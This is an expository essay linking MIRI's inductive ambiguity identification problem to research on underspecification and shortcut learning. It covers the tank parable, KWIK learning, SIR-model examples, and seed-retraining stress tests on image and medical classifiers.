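# Underspecification and Shortcut Learning as Evidence for the Inductive Ambiguity Problem

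## The inductive ambiguity problem

Inductive ambiguity arises when training data fits more than one plausible rule and does not settle which one its makers intended. A program trained on such data will still learn some rule, which may be the wrong one. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI, formulated this as a research problem called inductive ambiguity identification. They aimed to build learners that detect such cases and ask a person about them only when necessary.

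Machine-learning researchers later reported two phenomena that closely resemble the MIRI problem. Underspecification occurs when a training procedure can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models to rely on accidental cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but stop doing so when conditions change. The MIRI problem contains several claims, and the experiments bear on some of them far more than on others.

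### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "not cat". Instead of writing the rule for choosing labels themselves, its developers collect correctly labeled examples and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the program's many numerical parameters until its answers on the examples match the labels. The resulting program is called a model. Most current models are neural networks, whose parameters are arranged in successive layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The rule a network computes is implicit in its parameters, and its developers cannot simply read it from them.

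Developers usually train a network in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on a very large general dataset. Image models are often pretrained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories, and language models are pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the same network on a smaller dataset for a specific task, perhaps only a few hundred examples. Pretraining matters for ambiguity because it is one source of inductive bias, which is anything in a learner that makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

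Developers usually check a model by holding back part of the data they collected and measuring how often the model labels those examples correctly. This is an in-distribution test, since the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. It catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't distinguish between two rules that agree on everything the source produces. If rules *f* and *g* give the same label to every input the source can generate, they make the same errors on any held-out sample, however large. The difference between them shows only under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from the ones the model was trained on.

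### The problem as MIRI posed it

The MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) came to the problem through human values. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they thought it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for a simple task, so they considered systems that would learn what people value from labelled examples. They imagine a training set that marks many scenes of happy humans as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things showing signs of happiness are valuable, and a powerful system that had learned this rule might build large numbers of cheap animatronic figures. Every label is correct, but the set has no example in which apparent and actual happiness differ.

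This led them to a technical problem: given a training set and a world model (the system's internal representation of its environment), find the dimensions along which the training set carries no information. The system could then ask its operators about new cases that resemble the training data but vary along one of those dimensions. In the example, it would describe a smiling machine and ask whether that counts.

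A year later, Soares (2015) explained in *The Value Learning Problem* why careful data collection would not be enough. People can cover only the dimensions they think of, and some are too obvious to come to mind. Hardly anyone assembling pictures of happy people would think to add smiling dolls labeled "worthless". A system that asks its programmers about ambiguities could also go wrong. It might spend its first week on questions about wind patterns and its second on elevation differences, and ask whether people need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest. Strictly speaking, a finite training set leaves nearly everything open, including whether there is a breeze, so the difficulty lies in identifying the few open dimensions that people care about. Soares had no method for this but suggested that research on how humans learn concepts from sparse data might supply one.

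The fullest statement of the problem is in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 survey by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues that lists inductive ambiguity identification first among eight research topics. They widened the problem from values to classification in general. Jessica Taylor, the lead author, gave an example in a MIRI talk the same year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. If a training set for "cat" contains only house cats and dogs, the data may not settle whether a wild cat is a cat. In a safety-critical setting, she argued, the classifier should flag the wild cat as ambiguous instead of guessing. A list of safety problems that Dario Amodei and others published in 2016 included a very similar problem under the heading of robustness to distributional change, and Taylor and colleagues regarded the underlying technical challenge as the same.

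The MIRI version of the problem sets an unusually strict standard. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", because in some settings one small mistake can be catastrophic. They knew this would look extreme beside ordinary machine learning, where a low average error is a success. They therefore judged some tools insufficient that would otherwise look suitable, such as conformal prediction. This method returns a set of possible labels for each input and ensures, under a mild statistical assumption, that the set contains the true label in, say, 95% of cases. If an input is ambiguous, its set contains several labels.

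### The tank parable

Soares and Taylor et al. both explained the problem with a story from a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. In the article, the army trains an early neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden in a wood. The network does well, even on held-out pictures from the same two batches, but fails completely on new pictures taken in the same wood. Someone then notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

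The story is apt because the held-out pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures. "Contains a tank" and "has shadows" therefore agreed on every picture, so an in-distribution test could not have exposed the mistake.

The story is almost certainly untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected retellings from 1992 onwards, along with two recollections of the 1960s, and found that every chain of citations ends at Dreyfus or another secondary source. The Dreyfus brothers' 1992 article itself calls it a "legend". Nearly every detail varies: the decade, the country, whether the cameras were on the ground or in orbit, whether some of the tanks were plywood, and whether the network had picked up on cloud, shadow, time of day or how a laboratory had developed the film. The MIRI texts differ too. Soares cites the 1992 article but puts the tanks under cloud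 and the empty woods in sunshine, while Taylor and colleagues, citing the same article, describe a network that tells Soviet tanks from American ones.

Branwen's best guess is that the tank story began with an audience question. In a 2013 email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network trained to find tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to separate bright pictures from dim ones. Nothing indicates that anyone ever confirmed this. The talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank-recognition method in 1964. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. An earlier technical report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so if Branwen's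 reconstruction is right, the real system was protected against the mistake it became famous for.

The parable can therefore explain the problem but isn't evidence that the problem occurs. Branwen lists several real cases of the same kind. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a classifier of 54 kinds of insect that relied on bubbles in the alcohol around the specimens, because his assistants had photographed one kind at a time. Branwen nonetheless thinks that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now vary the brightness of training images and start from networks pretrained on pictures by a great many photographers, so no single shortcut works across all the pictures. This is a good reason to doubt that a network would detect only brightness, but a weaker one to dismiss cues that survive such treatment, as the bubbles did.

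### Borderline questions and rival rules

A learner can ask many questions and still miss the ambiguity. Suppose that in the hidden-tank version of the story, the learner has settled on brightness because it is a very simple rule, and wants to locate its boundary. A natural procedure is to query the cases closest to the boundary, so it shows the user plain grey patches at various intermediate levels. The user does not know what the patches are for, sees no tank in any of them, and answers "no" every time. The learner concludes that only very bright pictures count as tanks. The user's honest answers helped locate the boundary, but none of the questions tested whether brightness was the right concept.

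Finding the exact boundary of one concept is a different task from noticing that two concepts fit the same examples. A person shown the original photographs might point out that they differ both in whether they show tanks and in the weather, and ask which difference was meant. This requires considering at least two rules at once and finding a question that distinguishes them.

Active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label, can in principle do either. Taylor and colleagues describe an active learner that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and selects or synthesises an image on which they disagree, such as an American tank in sunshine. They also explain that existing methods fell short because most assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or test examples from a distribution that the learner could already sample during training. Both assumptions are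 too strong for a deployed system, whose own behaviour may change the inputs it receives. For example, once the Soviets learn how the classifier works, they may start disguising their tanks.

### KWIK learning

The framework that came closest to the MIRI standard, KWIK learning, was already eight years old. Li, Littman and Walsh devised it in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) with reinforcement learning in mind, where a program's own actions determine the data it sees.

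1. The learner receives a set *H* of hypotheses, each a function from inputs to outputs, together with an accuracy ε and a tolerated failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks one hypothesis *h\** from *H* as the true one. The learner does not know which.
3. In each round the environment presents an input *x*, which it may choose as awkwardly as it likes.
4. The learner either gives an answer or returns a special symbol, ⊥, meaning "I don't know".
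5. Any answer must lie within ε of the true value *h\**(*x*). One answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed δ.
6. After each ⊥ the learner observes the correct output, possibly with noise. The total number of ⊥s in a run must stay below a fixed bound.

KWIK learning is easier to understand alongside two older models of learning. In "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner gets labels for an initial batch of inputs and must then be accurate on further inputs from the same fixed distribution, which is roughly what an in-distribution test measures. In mistake-bound learning, the inputs can be anything, and the learner may make a limited number of errors. KWIK learning also allows any inputs but forbids errors, so the learner must ask questions when it doesn't know the answer. Because the inputs are arbitrary, distribution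 shift does not break the guarantee.

In the tank example, the Soviet tanks are photographed in sunshine and the American tanks under cloud, and *H* contains just two hypotheses. The type rule labels a picture by the make of the tank, and the brightness rule labels bright pictures "Soviet" and dim ones "American". Both fit all the training data.

| Picture | Type rule | Brightness rule | Learner's output |
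|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloudy | American | American | American |
| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | ⊥ |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | American | ⊥ |

As long as the pictures resemble the training set, the learner labels them without human help. The first time an American tank appears in sunshine, the two rules give different labels, so the learner returns ⊥ and a person supplies the label "American". That label contradicts the brightness rule, which the learner then deletes. Only the type rule is left, so when a Soviet tank appears under cloud, the learner labels it correctly without further help.

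The same reasoning works for any finite set of *k* deterministic hypotheses that contains the true one, as long as the labels are free of noise. Li and colleagues call the procedure the enumeration algorithm. The learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with the labels so far, answers when they all agree on the current input, and returns ⊥ to ask for the label when any two differ. It never errs, because the true hypothesis is always among those kept, so any answer they all agree on is correct. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, because two that give different outputs for the same input can't both match the label. The true hypothesis is never removed, so the learner can ask at most *k* − 1 questions.

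The bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of possible inputs. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one unknown patron starts fights and another unknown patron prevents them. With ten patrons, there are 1,024 possible groups of drinkers to make predictions about but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner that enumerates the assignments needs at most 89 questions.

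A learner needs more observations when labels are noisy. If the true output is a probability and the learner sees only the result of a coin flip weighted by it, a single label no longer eliminates a hypothesis. By Li and colleagues' formula, learning one unknown probability takes (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations, or 185 for an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05.

### Where the guarantee gives out

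A bound of *k* − 1 questions is useful only when *k* is fairly small. A set with one hypothesis for every setting of thirty yes-or-no parameters has about a billion members, and a neural network has vastly more than thirty parameters. Large sets sometimes have a structure that reduces the number of questions needed. For linear functions of *d* variables without noise, *d* questions are enough, since every further input is a combination of inputs already labelled. But Li and colleagues also show that structure can fail to help, as with rules of the form "the label is yes if all of these features are present", over *n* features. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" when in doubt and will err at most *n* + 1 times. A KWIK learner, which must never guess, may have to ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, because it learns very little about other combinations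 of features from a "no" on one of them. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of few variables, and that extending them to neural networks was an open question.

The other limit is the requirement that the true hypothesis be in the set, which learning theorists call realizability. Suppose the people who made the tank data wanted to label each tank by the army using it, rather than by its make or the brightness of the photo. The type rule and the brightness rule would both label a captured Soviet tank in American service, photographed in sunshine, as "Soviet". Because the rules agree, the learner would give that wrong answer without requesting a label. Without realizability, then, the learner's answers can be wrong even when it doesn't request a label. Li and colleagues left the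 unrealizable case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári proposed an "agnostic" version of KWIK in 2011, but Taylor and colleagues note that it may need exponentially many labels even for linear hypotheses.

The two limits trade off against each other. Enlarging the set of hypotheses can make realizability more plausible, but a larger set generally requires more questions, and many will be of the kind Soares worried about, because the set will contain rules that depend on wind and elevation. A set small enough to require few questions is more likely to leave out what people had in mind.

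Taylor's talk for MIRI described one attempt to ease the requirement. The learner starts from its own probability distribution *Q* over possible rules, while the world follows a different distribution *P*. The only assumption is that *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f* and some fixed number *k*. The learner may misjudge how likely each rule is, but it cannot underestimate any rule's probability by more than a factor of *k*. Taylor described the early results as somewhat promising and the work as unfinished. The approach still requires the learner to give some weight to anything that might be true.

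Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later made the trade-off more exact in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They study an agent that can act or consult a mentor at each step, where every action carries some chance of irreparable harm. They prove that in general an agent either keeps consulting the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They also give an algorithm whose consultation rate and gap in safety relative to the mentor both shrink to zero over time. It works when the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal.

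Plaut and colleagues also assume what they call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor approved for one input is almost as good for a similar input. For the tank classifier, whether this assumption holds would depend on how similarity is measured, so the ambiguity would lie in the choice of a measure rather than the choice of a rule. If the measure tracked only brightness, an American and a Soviet tank in the same sunshine would count as nearly identical inputs despite having opposite correct labels, and the assumption would be false.

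### Four claims

Inductive ambiguity, which the MIRI texts treat as a single problem, consists of four claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false.

1. *Data often fit several rules.* In the barest logical sense this is true of any finite data set. The claim with content is that real training sets, including large ones, often leave open several rules that a real training procedure might plausibly return.
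2. *The rules differ in ways that matter on new data.* Two rules might part only on inputs that never arise, or disagree about nothing that anyone cares about. Showing otherwise takes a test outside the original source of data, and some judgement about which errors are serious.
3. *A learner can notice this and ask.* Ordinary training returns one model, which has no rival to disagree with, and a single network can be highly confident where the data settle nothing. Evidence for this claim has to come from a method that detects the ambiguity itself, without a researcher who already knows where to look.
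4. *It can do so with few questions and no serious errors.* This is the standard that Taylor and colleagues set. KWIK learning meets it for small or simple sets of rules that contain the true one. For neural networks it would take either a comparable theorem under weaker assumptions or a record of performance in which the questions stay rare and the silences stay safe.

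## Mathematical models in which the data fit many answers

The claim that data often fit several rules is easiest to check in models small enough to solve on paper, because there we can work out which rule the learner has picked up. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2022; preprint 2020) analyses two such models, one of an epidemic and one of a simplified neural network, before turning to full-size systems.

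### The near-optimal set

D'Amour and colleagues use the word pipeline for the whole procedure that developers follow to train a model and check it. A pipeline returns one function *f* out of a class *F* of functions that it could have returned. Let err(*f*) be the average error of *f* on examples from the training source. The near-optimal set *F\** then contains every function whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

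*F\** = { *f* in *F* : err(*f*) ≤ lowest err + ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance. A pipeline is underspecified when *F\** contains functions that behave differently outside the training source. An in-distribution test can show that a model belongs to *F\**, but not which member of *F\** it is.

In 2001 Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models do about equally well on one task, according to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025). The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same death, and later writers call *F\** a Rashomon set. The right size for ε depends on the application, according to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), but the test's precision limits how small ε can usefully be. With 1,000 held-out examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy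 has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test cannot reliably rank two models that are half a point apart.

A large set of near-optimal models does not by itself prove that the data are ambiguous. Swapping two hidden units of a network along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function, so an enormous number of parameter settings may represent a single rule. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore measures three things separately: how many near-optimal models there are, how far their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different input features. Only the last two are relevant to inductive ambiguity.

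Researchers who study near-optimal sets often look for predictive multiplicity, meaning that equally accurate models give different answers on individual cases. This matters to a patient or loan applicant whose result depends on which model the developers happened to keep. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases from the training source, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. If both are perfect there, they never disagree. The tank parable shows a different phenomenon, because the type rule and the brightness rule have no predictive multiplicity on the original photographs but disagree completely once the weather changes.

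### An epidemic with two futures

The epidemic example uses the SIR model, a standard description of an infectious disease that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. It has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and *D* is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. If *s* and *i* are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, the infected share changes at the rate

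d*i*/d*t* = (β*s* − 1/*D*) *i*

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so *s* is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate *g* = β − 1/*D*. D'Amour and colleagues generated case counts from the model itself, so the true answer was among the candidates, and then fitted β and *D* to the early part of the curve. The early counts determine only *g*, so any β and *D* that give this value of *g* fit them equally well.

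Suppose cases are growing at 0.3 a day, doubling every 2.3 days. A disease with β = 0.8 that lasts 2 days produces this growth, since 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. So does a disease with β = 0.4 that lasts 10 days, since 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The two diseases differ in their reproduction number *R* = β*D*, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, which is 1.6 for the first and 4 for the second. Because β = *g* + 1/*D*, where *g* is the growth rate and *D* the duration, *R* = 1 + *gD*, so the growth rate determines *R* only if *D* is known.

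*R* determines the size of the peak. Infections stop growing when β*s* = 1/*D*, so *s* = 1/*R*. *The SIR model of an epidemic* (2021) shows that the susceptible share falls exponentially as the recovered share *r* rises, with *s* = e^(−*Rr*) when nearly everyone starts out susceptible. At the peak, *r* is therefore (ln *R*)/*R*. The rest of the population is infected, a share of 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*.

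| | Brief infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Duration *D*, in days | 2 | 10 |
| Early growth, per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reproduction number *R* | 1.6 | 4 |
| Still susceptible at the peak | 62.5% | 25% |
| Infected at the peak | 8% | 40% |
| Early growth if contacts halve | −0.1 | +0.1 |

A health service that planned for the brief infection but faced the long one would have five times as many simultaneous cases as it expected. It would also misjudge policy, because halving people's contacts halves β, which would end the brief infection but only slow the long one. D'Amour and colleagues plot a more extreme pair of forecasts, with peaks orders of magnitude apart. In their simulations, the fitting program's starting guess for *D* determined which forecast it produced, although that guess had nothing to do with the disease.

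In principle, later data would separate the two diseases. Once a tenth of the population has caught the infection, growth has slowed to 0.22 a day for the brief infection and 0.26 for the long one. But when only 1% have caught it, the rates are 0.292 and 0.296, and ordinary noise in case counts would hide the difference. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) show in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* that noise-free counts determine both parameters uniquely, but noisy counts leave them poorly determined for a long time. They simulated 1,000 noisy versions of an epidemic with a true *R* of 3, roughly modelled on New York City before the lockdown of March 2020, and fitted the parameters to each. The estimates lay along a line on which β − 1/*D* is constant, and the implied *R* ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until more than half the population had been infected.

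Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how quickly each quantity can be estimated from the data. In their main simulation, five days of observations made the true growth rate more than 25 times as probable as before, while β remained the hardest parameter to estimate. They conclude that the model forecasts short-term features, such as the timing of the peak, better than it recovers the mechanism. A government needs to know the mechanism to predict the effect of an intervention.

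In this example, a good question is how long patients stay infectious. Doctors can answer it by following a few patients, and that one number resolves the ambiguity. Epidemiologists do use outside evidence of this kind, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. They know which measurement to ask for because their equation has two meaningful parameters, and they can see from it what the data leave undetermined. Researchers can't use the parameters of a neural network this way.

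### Two networks with unrelated errors

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters will usually fit the examples exactly. For a simple case, suppose a linear model predicts *y* = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ and the only training example has *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 and *y* = 2. Every pair with *a* + *b* = 2 fits, whether *a* is 2 or −50. For a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the prediction is *a*, which could be any number. If a linear model has *p* weights and *n* training examples, where *n* is smaller than *p*, the exact solutions (if there are any) form a family of at least *p* − *n* dimensions.

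This counting argument does not establish underspecification, because the solutions might score differently on held-out data. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ vary independently in the training source, a held-out sample will reveal the errors of a model with *a* = −50. If the source only produces inputs with *x*₁ = *x*₂, no held-out sample will reveal them. D'Amour and colleagues found something close to this in genetic risk scores, where neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. The harder question is whether models can score equally well on held-out data without this kind of dependence between inputs.

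To answer it, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a random-feature model, a network with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *aⱼ* σ(*wⱼ* · *x*)

The function σ is fixed and nonlinear. The researchers draw the weights *wⱼ* at random and train only the weights *aⱼ*, which makes it possible to calculate the network's error when the network and the dataset are large. They then compare two networks, A and B, trained on the same examples with the same method but with separate random draws of *wⱼ*.

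Networks A and B have the same in-distribution error, yet their errors on individual inputs can be almost uncorrelated. In that case, if A's prediction is too high for some input, that gives almost no indication of whether B's is too high. Their predictions are still related because both networks approximate the same target, and the more accurate they are, the more similar their predictions.

D'Amour and colleagues next shifted the average of the inputs slightly, in a direction they had calculated from network A to increase its error. A's error roughly tripled, while B's barely changed. This is partly because B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, which makes the direction more or less random relative to B. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one, including the one along which B's mistakes grow.

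The shift is therefore adversarial, because someone who knew A's weights designed it to do damage. An ordinary change in conditions, such as a new camera, would not tend to line up with a particular network's weak direction. The same geometry that protects B from a shift aimed at A suggests that a shift in a random direction would leave both almost unharmed. The calculation shows that networks with equal scores can behave differently, but it does not estimate how often they do. The threefold increase is also not an upper limit, because D'Amour and colleagues left the search for the worst possible shift to future work.

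### Structural failure and underspecification

A model can rely on an accidental cue even when the training data are not ambiguous. Suppose that a classifier must tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and that branches hide the tank's distinguishing features in 20% of the pictures. Suppose also that the weather, and so the brightness of the picture, matches the type of tank in 80% of the pictures, whether or not the features are visible. A model that uses only these features is right when they are visible and guesses when they are hidden, so it scores 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%. A model that uses brightness when the features are hidden scores 80% plus 80% of 20%, or 96%.

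The model that uses brightness clearly fits the training data better, and it would also score higher on a held-out test. If the weather pattern later reverses, so that brightness matches the type in only 20% of pictures, that model's accuracy drops to 84% while the other's stays at 90%. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural. The accidental cue improves in-distribution accuracy, so the best-scoring model has to use it. More data from the same source would only strengthen the evidence for that model.

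If the features are visible in every picture and the weather always matches the type of tank, the type rule and the brightness rule both score 100%, as they did on the original photographs. D'Amour and colleagues link this to what statisticians call a lack of positivity, meaning that some combinations, such as an American tank in sunshine, cannot appear in the training data. The pipeline might return either rule, whichever one the makers intended.

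Only the ambiguous case illustrates the claim that data often fit several rules. In the structural case, the tank-only model scores six percentage points lower than the other model, and the developers' mistake is trusting the score. The difference matters for a learner that asks a question when its best-fitting rules disagree. In the ambiguous case it still has both rules to compare, but in the structural case it will have dropped the tank-only model before it could ask about the disagreement.

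In the structural case, a developer who forbids the use of brightness loses six points of measured accuracy and may have trouble persuading a client that this is an improvement. Where the pipeline is underspecified, the same restriction does not lower accuracy on the in-distribution test, since a model that obeys it is already in the near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues draw this conclusion for pipelines in general. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) similarly argues that noise in the world makes many models score about equally well, and that a large enough set of good models will probably include simple ones that a person can inspect.

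A structural failure should affect every model near the top of the in-distribution ranking in much the same way, whereas underspecification should cause models with equal in-distribution scores to perform differently from one another when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrained the same systems repeatedly and compared the results.

### What a proof can establish

The epidemic and random-feature network examples show that ambiguity can arise even when the data are collected carefully and the model class contains the true model. They also show that it can remain after a perfect in-distribution test result. By the counting argument, the data normally leave some freedom in the choice of parameters whenever there are more parameters than examples.

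Predicting how a model will perform under new conditions requires an assumption that in-distribution data cannot supply. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that performance on the training source cannot be used to choose a model for shifted data without further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists three reasons why a model with tiny error on its training source may fail elsewhere. The new inputs may fall in a region that the training data did not cover, the correct labels may follow a different rule there, or the model may depend on a shortcut. A change in the labelling rule can make every model in the near-optimal set fail at once, so a theorem about disagreement among those models would not cover this case.

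The mathematics also doesn't establish how often training produces each near-optimal model. The near-optimal set may contain a disastrous model that training almost never returns, because training does not sample the set evenly. Networks tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature, and this simplicity bias could steer nearly every run towards the intended rule or nearly every run away from it. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, note that the outcome may depend on choices as arbitrary as the random seed, the order of the training examples or the hardware. Whether those choices affect anything people care about depends on the pipeline and the conditions in which its model will be used.

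## Retraining the same model with different random seeds

A training program gives a neural network random starting weights and shuffles the training examples. Both steps use a random-number generator, whose output depends on a starting number called the seed. Developers have no reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8. If the two seeds produce models that score the same on the in-distribution test but behave differently on new data, then the developers' deliberate choices did not determine that behaviour.

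D'Amour and colleagues based their study of full-size systems on this observation. No one can write out the near-optimal set of a deep network, as they did for the epidemic model, but with enough computing power it is possible to sample a few of its members.

### The protocol

They apply the same procedure to every deep network in the study:

1. Change something arbitrary in the pipeline, usually the seed, and retrain. Repeat until there are enough models to compare.
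2. Measure each model's in-distribution score and confirm that the scores are nearly equal, so that every model counts as near-optimal.
3. Run all the models on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to check a property that the application needs and the in-distribution test doesn't measure.

A stress test may score the model separately on subgroups of the test data, such as patients with different skin types. It may use inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs. Or it may change one detail of an input that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes.

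Before D'Amour and colleagues accept scatter on a stress test as evidence of underspecification, they look at three of its properties.

- *Size.* They compare the spread on the stress test with the spread on the in-distribution test, or with the gaps between models of different design.
- *Unpredictability.* If the models that do best in-distribution also do best on the stress test, a developer could find them by ordinary testing, and the models were never really tied. The researchers measure this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.
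- *Systematic difference.* Ten models that made errors at the same rate would still get slightly different scores on a finite test. The researchers therefore look for signs that the models really treat inputs differently.

### Image classifiers

For the image experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet with 50 different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 times. These 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights but differed in the seed and in how the new weights were initialized.

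One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions to the ImageNet test images, here at their highest intensity. The other, ObjectNet, consists of photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and the spread, which is the standard deviation across the retrained models in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 spread | BiT accuracy | BiT spread |
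|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The researchers write that equally trained models "will often show widely divergent behavior" in real-world settings. For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy between seeds is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. Models two standard deviations below and above the average would score about 15% and 24% on the pixelated images. BiT varies almost as much when the contrast changes. On ObjectNet and on brightness changes, however, the seed hardly matters. Choosing one ResNet-50 seed over another would change accuracy on photographs like those in ObjectNet by a fraction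 of a percentage point.

Ordinary test accuracy did not predict accuracy on the corrupted images, since the confidence interval for every correlation between the two included zero. For BiT on ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so ordinary testing would have helped a developer somewhat.

Some seeds produce models that are systematically better at ObjectNet than others, though the difference would rarely matter in practice. The researchers calculated how much the ObjectNet scores would vary if errors were spread randomly across the models, and the actual variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and lower for BiT). On the ordinary ImageNet test, the variation was consistent with chance.

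D'Amour and colleagues also count how often two retrained models give different answers to the same image. The rate rises from 16% on ImageNet to 51% on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and from 6% to 25% for BiT. Most of this rise accompanies a rise in errors, so it may not be stronger evidence than the accuracies. The models make far more mistakes on ObjectNet, and models that are often wrong have more room to disagree. The disagreement rate divided by the error rate is 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and it rises from 0.46 to 0.53 for BiT.

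The drop in accuracy that all the models share is much larger than the differences among them. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50 model's accuracy by 56 points. Choosing the best seed would recover only a few of those points, while replacing ResNet-50 with BiT recovers 36.

### Medical predictions

The medical experiments are closer to systems that people might rely on. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. All ten started from the same kind of pretrained network, and only the random initialisation for fine-tuning varied. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. Such models are meant for clinics that are short of doctors, and these clinics do not all own the same type of camera.

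The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The scores varied more on the unfamiliar camera, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007 in a test that accounts for sample size. The new camera supplied only 287 test cases, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, so some of the extra variation could be sampling noise. The researchers also compared the calibration of two of the models, meaning how closely predicted risk matches how often the disease is present. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras and clearly different on the unfamiliar one.

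The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. The ten models again differ only in the starting weights of the fine-tuned layers, and the stress test measures their accuracy separately for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark. Accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than overall, but it varies more on small groups anyway. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels many times and checked how often accuracy varied as much on random groups of the same size.

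| Skin type | Patients' images in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows much more variation than sampling noise would produce. If no group had a real effect, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory, and they give more reason to test dermatology models by skin type than to draw conclusions about the models.

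The third system uses the hospital records of US veterans to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in a broad morning panel of tests, but patients who need closer monitoring often have extra samples taken at other hours, with fewer other tests. A model could therefore learn to predict injury partly from when and how staff order tests, and these habits differ between hospitals and change over time.

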